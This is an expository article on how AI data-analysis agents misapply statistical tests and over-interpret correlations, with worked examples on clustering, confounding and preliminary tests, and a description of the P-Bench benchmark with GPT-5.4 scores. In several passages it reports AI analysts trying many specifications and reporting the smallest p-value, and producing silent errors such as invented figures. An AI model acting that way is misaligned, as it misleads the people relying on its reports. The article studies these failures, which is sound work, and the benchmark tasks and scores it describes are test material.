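# How language models misread correlations and apply statistical methods mechanically in data analysis

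## What a data analysis assumes and what a correlation can show

Data analysis uses recorded observations to answer a question about the world they came from. An analyst obtains data, chooses a statistical method, runs it on a computer and explains the result in words. Large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text, can now do all of this. An *AI analyst* is a language model that receives data and a question, writes and runs analysis code, and reports a conclusion. Usually, a researcher puts the data files in a folder, starts the agent and gives it the question (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, *Inference After Coding Agents*, 2026). The instructions range from a detailed research design to little more than a request for something interesting. The agent inspects the data, tries a few statistical models, revises them and chooses an estimate to report. Gunsilius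 and colleagues cite a survey from early 2026 in which 20% of quantitative social scientists, and 39% of economists, regularly used such agents.

A computer can run almost any method on almost any table of numbers, but the result means what the analyst thinks it means only if certain *assumptions* about the data or their origin hold, at least roughly. Some conclusions depend on assumptions more than others. *Open Tabular Insight Extraction* (2026), a survey of AI systems that search tables for findings, separates descriptive conclusions from inferential and causal ones. Descriptive conclusions report what the table contains, while inferential and causal conclusions go beyond it and so need assumptions about the process that generated the data.

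### The question and the data

In an invented example, a regional education office has test scores for 100 pupils from each of 40 schools. Sixteen of the schools bought mathematics tutoring software last year and 24 did not. The office gives the file to an AI analyst and asks whether pupils in schools that bought the software score higher.

That sentence can be read as two questions. Read literally, it is a request to compare averages between two sets of schools as they are. But the office has a budget to decide on, and presumably wants to know how scores would change if more schools bought the software. The *estimand* is the exact quantity the analyst wants to estimate, and here it could be either the difference in averages or the effect of buying the software. *What Is Your Estimand?*, an article on social science methods, urges researchers to define this quantity without reference to any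 statistical model. The advice is sound, because a model will produce a coefficient even if that coefficient doesn't answer the analyst's question.

A careful analyst also checks which students a result covers. In 2022, Khan Academy, an online learning platform, published a study of 99 school districts that reported a gain of 0.26 standard deviations (a standard deviation is, roughly, the typical distance of a score from the average). According to Education Next (2025), that figure applied to students who used the program as recommended, and only 4.7% of students did. Holt (2024), in *The 5 Percent Problem*, adds that the few who benefit from such programs tend to be higher-income, higher-performing students. Their gain is a poor guide for an office that must decide for all students. An AI analyst can miss all of this because its code will run with just a column of scores and a column marking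 which schools bought the program.

An analyst also needs to know how the rows got into the file, including whether every pupil sat the test and whether a school that dropped the software after a month counts as a buyer. *Selection* distorts a comparison when entry into the data depends on the things being compared. If the buying schools excused their weakest pupils from the test, their average would rise without anyone having learned more mathematics. Selection can even create a correlation. Suppose the file holds only schools that applied for a grant, and that both an interest in software and good results make a school more likely to apply. The two will then be correlated within the file, usually negatively, even if they are unrelated in the region as a whole. The code will still run without errors, because nothing in the data shows that schools are missing.

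### The test and what it takes for granted

The textbook method for comparing two averages is the t-test. Suppose pupils in the buying schools average 508 points and the others average 500, on a scale with a standard deviation of 100. A t-test on the 4,000 pupils gives a p-value of 0.013 and a 95% confidence interval for the difference of 1.7 to 14.3 points.

The p-value is calculated by assuming a *null hypothesis*, here that the two kinds of school differ only by chance. It is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis and every other assumption of the method were true. Under those assumptions, a gap of eight points or more, in either direction, would turn up about 13 times in 1,000 repetitions. This does not mean there is a 1.3% probability that there is no real difference, because the calculation already assumes there is none. People with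 training make this mistake too. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including statisticians and methodology teachers, and found misreadings in every group.

By convention, analysts call a result *significant* when its p-value is at or below 0.05. The *false positive rate* is how often a test reports an effect when there is none, and at this threshold it is 5% if the test's assumptions hold. This rate describes the test over many uses, not the probability that any one result is wrong. A *95% confidence interval* contains the effect sizes that the same test would not reject at the 0.05 threshold. Over many uses, 95% of such intervals would contain the true value if the assumptions hold.

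Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that a small p-value counts against the whole set of assumptions behind it and does not show which one is false. The t-test assumes *independence of observations*, which means that once the analyst knows which group each pupil belongs to, one pupil's score must give no information about another's. This assumption fails here because pupils at the same school share teachers, a timetable and a neighbourhood. Statisticians call data *clustered* when the observations come in groups whose members resemble one another. Schools also made the decision to buy, so the office has 40 observations of that decision, not 4,000. If a tenth of the variation in scores lies between schools, a method that allows for clustering gives an interval from about −14 to 30, which includes zero.

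Some violations matter less. Strictly, the t-test also assumes that scores follow a bell curve, but with thousands of independent pupils a moderate skew would hardly change the answer. A careful analyst therefore has to check which assumptions fail and whether each failure matters here. The t-test function does neither check, and it computes a p-value from two columns without using the school identifiers in the same file.

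The last assumption is that the analyst fixed the analysis before seeing the data. A *specification* is one complete set of analytic choices, covering variables, sample, model and standard errors (a standard error measures how uncertain an estimate is). An AI analyst could try mathematics and reading, girls and boys, with and without the small schools, and report whichever specification gives the smallest p-value. With twenty independent tests and no effect anywhere, the chance of at least one p-value at or below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Even without bad intentions, as Gunsilius and colleagues point out, looking at the data and then revising the analysis makes the choice of test depend on the numbers that the test uses. The usual guarantee on the false positive rate then no longer applies, because it holds only for an analysis fixed beforehand.

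After calculating the estimates, the analyst writes the *verdict*, a statement of whether the results support the hypothesis. The easy way to write one is to check whether the p-value falls below 0.05. *The ASA Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), the American Statistical Association's guidance, warns against such mechanical rules. It says the conclusion should also draw on the design of the study, the quality of the measurements, evidence from elsewhere and the validity of the assumptions. An AI analyst can write a fluent paragraph that leaves out all four.

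### Observing and intervening

Suppose the office obtains scores from the whole country, the AI analyst accounts for clustering, and the eight-point gap remains, with an interval far from zero. The correlation is then hard to attribute to chance, but it does not show that the software raised anyone's score.

Wealthy schools can afford software, and their pupils might have scored higher even without it. Wealth would then be a *confounder*, a variable that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome and so makes them correlate. Confounding can even reverse the apparent direction of an effect. Hernán and Robins (2020), in *Causal Inference*, imagine that aspirin halves the risk of death over five years, but that doctors mostly prescribe it to people at high risk of dying from heart disease. People who take aspirin then die one and a half times as often as those who don't, and a doctor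 who mistook this correlation for aspirin's effect would withhold a drug that saves lives.

The outcome may also influence the supposed cause, which is called *reverse causation*. Perhaps schools with good results received a bonus and spent it on software. A correlation coefficient can't show the direction of influence because statistical dependence is symmetric while causation is not, as Didelez notes in *Causal Reasoning and Inference in Epidemiology*. The purchase dates, if recorded, would help show which came first.

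Both problems come from the difference between observing and intervening, for which there is a compact notation. Write *A* = 1 for a school that bought the software and *Y* for the score. Then E(*Y* | *A* = 1) is the average score in schools that happened to buy, and E(*Y* | do(*A* = 1)) is the average score if someone stepped in and made every school buy. The office's data contain the first directly. The average causal effect is a difference between two quantities of the second sort:

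E(*Y* | do(*A* = 1)) − E(*Y* | do(*A* = 0)).

An association compares two different groups, whereas an effect compares one population under two conditions. Hernán and Robins illustrate this with an imaginary family of 20, 13 of whom receive a heart transplant. The average effect of a transplant is zero, because 10 of the 20 would have died if all had received one and 10 would have died if none had. But 7 of the 13 recipients die, compared with 3 of the other 7, so transplants are associated with a higher death rate. In real data, each person is seen under only one of the two conditions.

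A causal effect is *identifiable* if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it, under stated assumptions. If the office had drawn lots to decide which schools got the software, wealth could not have influenced the draw, and the difference in average scores between schools with and without the software would estimate its effect. Without a lottery, the analyst can compare schools that had similar family incomes and similar scores before the purchase. This works if those records capture everything that influenced both purchase and results. If energetic head teachers buy software and also raise scores, and the file holds no measure of their energy, the comparison fails, and adding more schools will only narrow the interval around a wrong estimate. Schools also present a problem that Hernán and Robins call interference. A pupil who learns from the software may help a classmate who never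 opened it, so "the effect on a pupil" has no single meaning until the analyst specifies whether the other pupils use the software.

The analyst has to use knowledge of schools to judge whether head teachers matter in this way, because the answer isn't in the data. An AI analyst can skip this step, since a regression with income and earlier scores added runs equally well whether or not the effect is identifiable. Being able to run code does not solve this problem by itself. In *Trusting your LLM*, Dotter and Shao (2026) asked several models 35 questions about US census survey data. Code execution helped most with the descriptive questions, and performance on the causal ones varied from model to model.

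### Two failures, and some errors of another sort

*Mechanical application* means running a standard method without checking whether its assumptions hold or whether a violation matters in the case at hand. The t-test that treated 4,000 pupils as independent is one example. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) describes another, in which GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, tested whether the number of mutations in a tumour is correlated with the tumour's purity. The model identified a few extreme values but ran an ordinary linear regression anyway, and it reported a highly significant association that those values had produced. A rank-based test, which extreme values cannot dominate, showed no significant association.

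*Over-interpretation* is stating a stronger conclusion, usually a causal one, than the data and design support: "the software raises scores by eight points".

Either error can occur without the other. Suppose an analysis uses the naive t-test and reports that "pupils in buying schools scored higher on average (p = 0.013), and these data cannot show whether the software is the reason". This verdict is properly cautious about cause, but it overstates the evidence because the p-value is wrong. With a correct p-value, the same sentence would be sound. Now suppose an analysis of the national data handles clustering properly and then concludes that the software works. The conclusion is wrong even though every number is right. The distinction matters because a better test would fix the first analysis but not the second.

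A report can over-interpret a correlation without using the word "cause". *Covariate selection strategies and estimands*, a review of 66 medical articles, found the term "risk factor" in 59 of them. Some authors avoided explicit causal language, as many journals require for observational studies, but then discussed their risk factors as targets for intervention, which makes sense only if changing the factor changes the outcome. Vague wording does not seem to protect readers either. In the experiment behind *Hedges, mottes, and baileys*, participants judged policy recommendations to be at least as well supported when an abstract used ambiguous statistical language as when it used plain causal language. "Software purchase is linked to higher scores, and the remaining schools should consider it" is an over-interpretation because the recommendation assumes that buying the software raises scores.

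Coding errors and invented numbers are a separate problem, because an analyst can make them even with a well-chosen test and a cautious conclusion. Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Fail Loudly*, use the term "silent errors" for plausible but incorrect outputs that arrive without any sign of failure. In one of their cases, an agent asked to put two top-five rankings side by side merged them without a rule for pairing the entries and returned a tidy table of 25 rows. *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026), a study of models that prepare survey data, found the same pattern with its weakest model. The scripts ran without warnings, and only a cell-by-cell comparison with the correct dataset exposed the mistakes. In the tutoring case, a silent error could be attaching scores to the wrong schools or reporting an average that no code ever computed.

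These categories can overlap in a single answer. In *Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?*, Rechtorík, Dušek and Kasner (2026) used a language model to label the faults in answers from two open models, with separate labels for wrong methods, unsupported assumptions, misinterpreted results, implementation errors and invented values. Implementation errors were much rarer than misinterpretation, and most answers labelled as using a wrong method were also labelled as misinterpreting results. The misinterpretation label covers any misreading of a computed result, not only over-interpretation.

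### How the kinds of evidence differ

Researchers can use statistical theory to work out how far a violated assumption shifts a result, but they have to observe AI analysts at work to find out how often those analysts overlook a violation. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) lists several ways researchers have done this, including tests of whether code works, repeated AI analyses of one dataset, and experiments that alter the prompt or the data.

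Tests with an answer key measure errors on real data, provided that the key is right. Miao and colleagues take their answer key from reference analyses checked by experts, but concede that several methods may be defensible for one task. With simulated data, the researcher knows the truth because they wrote it into the program. Gunsilius and colleagues gave agents datasets in which every true effect was zero, so any significant finding had to be false. However, simulated data may lack the complications of real data.

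An experiment that changes only the wording of a request can show that the wording altered the conclusion, but it cannot show which conclusion was correct unless the right answer is known. *Many-analyst studies*, in which many independent teams or AI analysts test one hypothesis on the same data, have the same limit. They measure how much analysts disagree, but analysts who agree may share a mistake. Reports from practice prove that an error has occurred in real work, but they seldom include the number of analyses that went well. Trials of remedies compare error rates with and without a safeguard, and their results are most reliable for the tasks and models tested.

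## When a violated assumption changes the answer

A violated assumption may leave a result almost unchanged or make it worthless, and a short calculation often shows which. For a significance test, statisticians can calculate how far a particular violation moves the false positive rate from 5%, or they can estimate the change by simulating thousands of datasets that have the violation but no effect and counting the significant results.

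### Clustered data

Suppose that each school in the tutoring example has 50 pupils. Let σ² be the variance of one pupil's score (the square of its standard deviation), and let *r* be the correlation between the scores of two pupils at the same school. If pupils were independent, the average of a school with *m* pupils would have variance σ²/*m*. When scores within a school correlate, high scores tend to come together and the deviations cancel less. The sum of *m* scores then has *m*(*m* − 1) covariances of size *r*σ² in addition to its *m* variances, so the variance of the average is

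σ²/*m* × (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*).

Statisticians call the second factor the *design effect*. With 50 pupils per school and *r* = 0.1 it is 5.9. If whole schools either get the software or don't, the real standard error is therefore √5.9, or 2.43, times the one that an ordinary t-test computes. The t-test calls a difference significant when it exceeds 1.96 computed standard errors, which is only 0.81 real ones. Chance alone produces a difference that large about 42% of the time. The same calculation gives these false positive rates for other values:

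| Pupils per school | *r* = 0.01 | *r* = 0.05 | *r* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| 50 | 11% | 29% | 42% |
| 100 | 16% | 42% | 55% |

A correlation of 0.1 between pupils at the same school is plausible. *Effects of bystander programs on the prevention of sexual assault*, a review of programs for adolescents and college students, assumed that value for studies that reported none. It called the figure liberal but cited research on trials in education to support it. Much smaller correlations also matter if the clusters are big enough. Nugent and Kleinman (2021), in *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials*, point out that with *r* = 0.01 and 1,000 observations per cluster, the standard error should be about 3.3 times larger than one that assumes independence. Testing more pupils at the same schools doesn't solve the problem, because the computed standard error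 keeps shrinking while the real one levels off. At *r* = 0.1, a school never supplies more information about the average than ten independent pupils would.

Observations can also be correlated in more than one way. In *How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?* (2004), Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan added made-up laws to data on the wages of about 540,000 American women from 1979 to 1999. In each run they picked a year and 25 of the 50 states at random, then estimated the law's "effect" using difference-in-differences, which compares the change in wages in those states with the change elsewhere. Because the laws did not exist, only about 5% of the runs should have given a significant effect, but 67.5% did when they used ordinary standard errors.

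Allowing for the resemblance between women in the same state and year lowered the false positive rate only to 44%. The remaining excess came from resemblance over time. A state with unusually high wages one year tends to have them the next, and a law stays in force once passed, so 21 years of data on one state are far from 21 independent observations. When Bertrand and colleagues made the invented laws uncorrelated from year to year, the rate fell to 5%. An analyst who adjusts for the wrong grouping can report "clustered standard errors" and still have a false positive rate near 50%.

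Economists had mostly overlooked this problem. Of 92 published difference-in-differences papers that Bertrand and colleagues surveyed, 65 potentially had it. Only five of those tried to correct for it, and four used a technique that did very little. A simple correction that works is to average each state's data into one period before the law and one after it, and to adjust the test for the small number of states.

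A small number of clusters can cause false positives even when the analysis allows for clustering. When Nugent and Kleinman simulated trials without covariates, a t-test on the cluster averages kept the false positive rate close to 5% in every setting. The likelihood ratio test, a common alternative, gave too many false positives when there were few clusters and the correlation within them was high. *Increased risk of type I errors in cluster randomised trials* reviewed 99 trials that assigned whole clusters to a treatment, and judged 64 to be at risk. Only 14 of the 64 reported no allowance for clustering. The other 50 analysed individuals in fewer than 40 clusters, the minimum the review assumed, without reporting a correction for the small number.

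Analysts can also adjust for clustering when there is no need. In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) simulated a population of 100 clusters in which a coin flip decided each individual's treatment. The treatment effect was +1 in half of the clusters and −1 in the other half. In a random sample of about 100,000 people, the ordinary standard error was 0.004 and the clustered one was 0.100. The ordinary one was right because neither sampling nor treatment assignment was done by cluster, and the sample covered every cluster of interest. An analyst therefore can't choose between the two standard errors by looking at how much they differ. Abadie and colleagues argue that the choice depends on how people were sampled and assigned to treatment, which can't be determined from the data alone.

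### Unequal variances in groups of unequal size

The classic version of the t-test, Student's, assumes that both groups have the same variance and pools their data to estimate it. Suppose that two groups of pupils have the same true average, but that the first has 10 pupils with a standard deviation of 4 and the second has 40 pupils with a standard deviation of 1. The pooled variance is about

(9 × 16 + 39 × 1) / 48 = 3.81,

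which is far too low for the small group, where most of the uncertainty lies. The test computes a standard error of √(3.81 × (1/10 + 1/40)) = 0.69, whereas the real one is √(16/10 + 1/40) = 1.27. A difference of 1.39 points is enough for significance, and chance exceeds that roughly 28% of the time. (This treats the pooled variance as fixed. It actually varies from sample to sample, which pushes the rate slightly higher.)

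If the larger group instead has the larger standard deviation, false positives almost disappear, but the test also misses real differences. With 25 pupils in each group, the pooled formula gives the correct standard error, so the violation hardly matters. *Analyzing lognormal data* found the same pattern in simulations with skewed data, using versions of the tests designed for such data.

Welch's t-test estimates the two variances separately and adjusts for how little data the more uncertain estimate rests on. In this example it therefore requires a larger difference, as a test on a much smaller sample would. *Why Psychologists Should by Default Use Welch's t-test Instead of Student's t-test* (2017) recommends it as the default, arguing that equal variances are rare in psychology. *Why psychologists should not default to Welch's t-test* (2025) disagrees. According to its supplementary data,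 Welch's test keeps the false positive rate close to 5% for normal data even when group sizes and standard deviations differ, but gives too many false positives when the data are skewed and the groups unequal in size. The paper also questions whether real groups often differ in variance while having exactly equal means. If they seldom do, false positives like those in the example above are less common than the arithmetic suggests. But neither objection is a reason to prefer Student's test when a group of 10 pupils varies more than a group of 40.

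Switching to a *rank test*, which replaces the values with their positions in the sorted list, is not safe either. *Robustness of statistical methods* cites simulations with two skewed distributions of unequal variance, in which the error rate was 8.3% for Welch's test and 49.1% for the Wilcoxon rank test. The likely reason is that the rank test is sensitive to whether values from one group tend to exceed values from the other, which can happen even when the averages are equal.

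### Data that do not follow a bell curve

A moderate skew hardly affects a t-test on thousands of pupils, because the test requires the averages, not the individual scores, to roughly follow a bell curve, or *normal distribution*. By the *central limit theorem*, the average of many independent values is approximately normal whatever the distribution of the values, as long as their variance is finite. Skewness, which measures how lopsided a distribution is, shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* when *n* values are averaged. The exponential distribution, which has a long right tail and describes some kinds of waiting times, has a skewness of 2, so an average of 100 such values has a skewness of 0.2.

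If the two groups have the same size and shape, most of the remaining skewness cancels when the analyst subtracts one average from the other. In *To test or not to test*, Rochon, Gondan and Kieser (2012) drew pairs of equal-sized samples from the exponential distribution and ran Student's t-test on them. The false positive rate was 4.5% with 10 values per group and 4.7% with 50.

The shape of the data matters more when samples are small, when the outcome is skewed and the groups differ greatly in size, or when extreme values are frequent. For some distributions, the central limit theorem doesn't hold. The average of a thousand values from the Cauchy distribution, which has no finite mean, varies as much as a single value. Shape also matters at any sample size when the conclusion is about individuals. Whether "95% of pupils score within 1.96 standard deviations of the average" is true depends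 on the distribution of the scores themselves, which a larger sample doesn't change.

An analyst can also keep the false positive rate at 5% but miss more real effects than necessary. In *Should We Test the Model Assumptions Before Running a Model-based Test?*, Shamsudheen and Hennig (2023) simulated groups of 20 and 30 with a real difference between them. When the data had heavy tails, meaning frequent extreme values, Welch's test missed the difference in 41% of runs and a rank test missed it in 26%. With exponential data, Welch's test missed it in 34% of runs and the rank test in 49%, so non-normality alone is not a reason to choose a rank test.

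### Outliers and two kinds of correlation

A single extreme value can dominate a correlation. Pearson's coefficient, the usual measure, shows how closely the points follow a straight line. If 20 points have no correlation and both variables have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, adding one point at 10 on both raises Pearson's coefficient from 0 to 0.83, with a p-value far below 0.001. Spearman's coefficient, which is Pearson's coefficient calculated on ranks, rises only to 0.14, because it uses only the new point's rank, which is first on both variables. The point would affect Spearman's coefficient equally at 3 or at 10, as long as it still ranked first.

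This is how the model in the tumour-purity case got its highly significant association. But the two coefficients also differ without outliers. If *x* runs from 1 to 5 and *y* is 10 to the power *x*, Spearman's coefficient is exactly 1 because *y* always rises with *x*. Pearson's is 0.76 because the points don't lie on a line. Spearman's coefficient measures whether one variable tends to rise with the other, and Pearson's measures how well a straight line describes the relationship. An analyst who swaps one for the other after seeing the data is answering a different question, and the report should state this.

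Whether to limit the influence of an extreme value depends on where it came from. *Robust tests should be the default, not the backup* (Höfler, 2026) distinguishes outliers, which belong to another population, from extreme values that belong to the population under study but should not dominate the result. In Höfler's example, two groups of 30 have the same main distribution, but some values are contaminated and are 5 units higher on average. The probability of contamination is 0.05 in the control group and 0.15 in the experimental group. Ordinary regression gives a difference of 1.26 between the groups (p = 0.012), while robust regression, which gives extreme values less weight, gives 0.36 (p = 0.307).

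Höfler treats the first result as a false alarm. That is correct if the contaminated values are faulty measurements, but no formula can determine whether they are. The set-up makes the true averages differ by 0.10 × 5 = 0.5. If the contaminated values came from patients whom the treatment had helped a great deal, the significant result would be correct, and the robust method would have played down the most important finding in the data.

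### Many tests

If no effects exist, the chance of at least one significant result at the 0.05 level rises from 64% with 20 independent tests to 72% with 25 (1 − 0.95²⁵). The expected number of significant results from 25 tests is 25 × 0.05 = 1.25.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. At 0.05/25 = 0.002 per test, the probability of any false positive falls to 4.9%, and it stays at or below 5% even when the tests are not independent. The stricter threshold also makes real effects harder to detect. A study with an 80% chance of detecting a certain effect at the 0.05 threshold has only a 39% chance at 0.002. The correction must also count every test the analyst ran. If the analyst ran 25 tests and mentions three, a reader who divides by three will use a threshold more than eight times too lenient.

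A list of findings can mislead even when some of the effects are real. Suppose that 5 of the 25 effects are real and that each test detects a real effect 80% of the time. On average, the tests of those 5 effects produce four true findings, and the other 20 tests produce one false one. A fifth of the significant results are wrong, although each test has a false positive rate of 5%.

### A confounder that nobody recorded

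In the cases so far, the trouble was mostly a wrong standard error or an unsuitable summary. A missing confounder shifts the estimate itself. Let *b* be the true effect of the software on scores, let *c* be the number of points by which scores rise with each unit of family wealth, and let *d* be the average difference in wealth between schools that bought the software and schools that didn't. If the effects simply add up, the difference in average scores is

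*b* + *c* × *d*.

With *b* = 0, *c* = 2 and *d* = 0.5, software that has no effect appears to raise scores by 2 × 0.5 = 1 point. If the software lowered scores, with *b* = −1, it would appear to have no effect.

More data make this worse. Suppose that scores have a standard deviation of 10, that the two groups are equally large and, for simplicity, that pupils are independent. With 400 pupils, the standard error is 1 point, and the test finds a significant effect of the useless software about 17% of the time. With 40,000 pupils, the standard error is 0.1, so the spurious effect is ten standard errors from zero and practically every test is significant. The usual diagnostics can all look fine, because the deviations from the fitted line may be normal, equally spread and independent.

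If the file records wealth, comparing schools of equal wealth removes the bias in this example. That doesn't mean an analyst should adjust for every available column. If the software works only by getting pupils to practise more, comparing pupils with equal practice time will show no effect, however large the real one is.

### One correlation, two causal models

Imagine hours spent on the software (*A*) and test scores (*Y*), both rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. In one possible world, practice raises scores:

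*Y* = 0.5*A* + *E*,

where *E* stands for all other influences, is independent of *A* and has variance 0.75. The correlation between *A* and *Y* is 0.5. In another possible world, practice does nothing, and a pupil's motivation *U*, also with variance 1, drives both:

*A* = √0.5 × *U* + *E*₁ and *Y* = √0.5 × *U* + *E*₂,

where *E*₁ and *E*₂ are independent of *U* and of each other and have variance 0.5. The correlation is √0.5 × √0.5, which is again 0.5.

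If all the variables are normal, the two worlds produce the same distribution of *A* and *Y*, because the means, variances and correlation determine that distribution and are the same in both. No scatter plot, residual plot or assumption test that uses only *A* and *Y* can therefore tell the worlds apart. Yet raising every pupil's practice by one unit would raise average scores by 0.5 in the first world and by 0 in the second. To tell which world the data came from, an analyst needs something beyond those two columns, such as a measure of motivation or a lottery that decided who practised.

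Some methods infer the direction of causation from two variables alone, using assumptions about the shape of the relationship in place of the missing information. *Statistical Inference for Bivariate Functional Causal Discovery* (2026) reports that one such method chose the true direction in every simulated dataset when the assumed functions were right. The procedure was sensitive to one particular wrong function, but the paper does not establish that every wrong function would be detectable.

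A similar limit applies to interference between pupils. *On the Impossibility of Specification Testing of Interference Models* (2026) proves that no test can detect every departure from an assumed model of interference. It adds that tests can still be useful when they target a specific kind of departure.

### Testing the assumptions first

Much of the research on testing assumptions before choosing a statistical method is surprisingly critical of the practice, according to a review by Shamsudheen and Hennig. Some textbooks recommend a two-stage procedure of this kind for comparing two groups. The analyst first runs a normality test, often the Shapiro–Wilk test, then uses a t-test if the data pass and a rank test if they fail. This takes a few lines of code, so an AI analyst can easily apply it to everything.

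Passing a normality test is weak support for normality, because normality is the null hypothesis and the test has only failed to reject it. *Why checking model assumptions using null hypothesis significance tests does not suffice* argues that such a test doesn't tell the analyst how strongly the data support the assumption. As Höfler notes, normality tests have little power in small samples, where a violation can do the most damage, and in large samples they flag departures too slight to matter.

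A subtler problem arises when a preliminary test selects which samples get analyzed. Rochon and colleagues ran t-tests on exponential samples with and without first requiring them to pass a Shapiro–Wilk test for normality. Without the preliminary test, the false positive rate for groups of 50 was 4.7%. Among pairs in which both samples had passed at the 0.10 level, it was 21%. When the preliminary test was applied to the deviations from the group averages instead, the rate among pairs that passed reached 79%, even at the 0.005 level. The rates rose because the preliminary test selected samples that happened to look normal, and such samples are a poor guide to the population they came from.

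Rochon and colleagues also measured the error rate of the procedure as a whole, and it stayed between 4.7% and 5.6%, so these figures are not a decisive case against preliminary tests. The overall rate is an average of the rates in the two branches, weighted by how often the analyst ends up in each. In large exponential samples the Shapiro–Wilk test almost always rejects, so the distorted error rate of the t-test rarely matters in this procedure. If one pair in a thousand passed, the overall rate would be 0.001 × 79% + 0.999 × 5%, or about 5.1%.

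In general, the harm a preliminary test does depends on how closely it is related to the main test. Even if an assumption holds, keeping only the data that pass a test of it changes their distribution, so the assumption no longer holds exactly. Hennig calls this form of the problem the misspecification paradox. The econometrician Aris Spanos replies that the two tests are used to answer different questions about the data. For normal data, the simulations support Spanos, since the t-test's error rate stayed near 5% with or without the preliminary test.

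In a crossover trial, each patient receives two treatments in turn. Analysts often used to test first whether the earlier treatment still affected the later result. Shamsudheen and Hennig describe an analysis by Freeman, who found that this preliminary test inflated the false positive rate of the main comparison whether or not there was any carry-over.

A preliminary test can also detect a violation correctly and still lead to a worse analysis. In the simulation that compared Welch's test with a rank test, Shamsudheen and Hennig also ran a procedure that chose between the two with a Shapiro–Wilk test. All three methods kept the false positive rate close to 5%, with 5.3% as the highest figure. Over 100,000 simulated datasets, they missed a real difference this often:

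| Shape of the data | Welch's test | Rank test | Normality test, then choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 8% | 9% | 8% |
| Heavy tails | 41% | 26% | 27% |
| Exponential | 34% | 49% | 48% |
| Mildly skewed | 9% | 8% | 7% |

With heavy tails, the preliminary test led to the better method. With exponential data, it usually detected the non-normality correctly but then led the analyst to the method that missed half of the real differences. Shamsudheen and Hennig conclude that checks should separate harmful violations from harmless ones, and that many work badly because they test whether the model is true.

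Statisticians disagree about what to do instead of testing for normality first. Fay and Proschan, as quoted in *Probability Models in Statistical Data Analysis* (2020), hold that the choice between the t-test and the rank test "should not be based on a test of normality", and they favour the rank test in cases of doubt. Rochon and colleagues also advise against the preliminary test, but the t-test did well in their simulations. The disagreement comes largely from the data each had in mind, since Rochon and colleagues simulated no heavy-tailed distributions. Höfler proposes using a robust test from the start, which also removes the temptation to run two tests and call the results "mixed" when they conflict. This works well when outliers are likely and the analyst cares about the typical case, but less well when the estimand is an average that extreme cases legitimately raise.

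There is more agreement about unequal variances. Most of the studies in Shamsudheen and Hennig's review advise against a preliminary test, and many recommend always using Welch's test, because it performs almost as well as the standard t-test when the variances are equal. For correlation over time in regression, however, one simulation study found that a preliminary test performed well whether or not the correlation was present.

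Running every available check is therefore also mechanical. In the tutoring example, an AI analyst could run a Shapiro–Wilk test on the 4,000 scores, find a slight departure from normality, switch to a rank test and report that it had verified the assumptions. The rank test also assumes that pupils are independent, so its p-value would be wrong for the same reason as before. To find the violation that matters, the analyst has to know that schools, not pupils, bought the software.

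## Tests with an answer key: choosing a method and noticing flawed data

To test whether AI analysts notice violations that change an answer, researchers give them tasks with known answers. A typical task consists of a data file, a description of its columns and a question. The task doesn't name a statistical method, so the model has to choose one, run it and report a conclusion. A program compares that conclusion with a hidden reference answer. Some researchers also plant a flaw in the file, such as a few absurd values, to see whether the model reacts to it.

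Earlier tests left out most of this. StatQA, from 2024, tested whether models could pick a suitable procedure from multiple-choice options, but Miao and colleagues point out that it did not have them run the analysis. Recognising a textbook method in a list is easier than discovering from a data file that the usual method is unsuitable.

### How P-Bench works

The tumour-purity example comes from P-Bench, a test of 425 tasks that Miao and colleagues published in 2026. They took the tasks from economics papers in leading journals, biology papers with public cancer data, and biostatistics teaching materials from Vanderbilt University. An automated pipeline built on a language model picked out statistical claims in these sources and reran the analysis behind each one. For economics it used the deposited code, and for biology it rebuilt the analysis from the paper's methods section. It dropped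 any claim it could not reproduce. Reviewers with statistical training then checked every task and repaired or removed the faulty ones. The answer key records the p-value from the rerun and whether to reject the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level.

The reference analyses fall into 17 categories of method, from t-tests to Cox regression, which models the time until an event such as death. No category accounts for more than 19% of the tasks, so a model can't do well by always running the same test. A task counts as hard if its reference method needs careful specification and checking of assumptions, or if the designers planted a flaw in the data. These flaws include outliers, clustered observations and a spread that differs from one part of the data to another. There are 222 hard tasks and 203 easy ones.

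In one task, the model has to use data from a randomised trial of older people living alone in Tamil Nadu, India, to test whether phone therapy without cash support reduced depression three weeks later. It has to infer that the rows are not independent from two details in the request: there were three rounds of interviews, and the data has a column of personal identifiers. The reference analysis fits a mixed-effects regression to 3,009 rows from 1,113 people, which accounts for the similarity between rows from the same person. The estimated effect was not significant (p = 0.876).

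Miao and colleagues score each answer in two ways. The lenient score only requires the right decision. The strict score also requires a p-value close to the reference, and it measures closeness on the scale of the bell curve. If Φ⁻¹ is the function that turns a probability into a position on that curve, a p-value *p* becomes

*z*(*p*) = Φ⁻¹(1 − *p*/2),

so that 0.05 becomes 1.96. An answer passes if its *z* is less than 0.5 away from the reference value. In the therapy trial, any p-value above about 0.51 would do. Another task asks whether mutations in a gene called PTEN are associated with metastatic disease in colorectal cancer, and its reference p-value is 0.0146. There the model has to report something between about 0.003 and 0.05.

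The strict score catches errors that don't change the decision. Suppose an analysis that ignores clustering gives p = 0.000001 and one that allows for it gives p = 0.03. Both reject the null hypothesis, but the first greatly overstates the evidence. The strict score can also be too severe. As written, the formula fails a model that reports p = 10⁻⁸ when the key has 10⁻¹⁰, although readers would draw the same conclusion from either value.

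### What the scores mean

GPT-5.4 attempted every task three times, with these average results:

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Right decision | 92.9% | 58.3% |
| Right decision and a p-value close to the reference | 64.7% | 30.5% |

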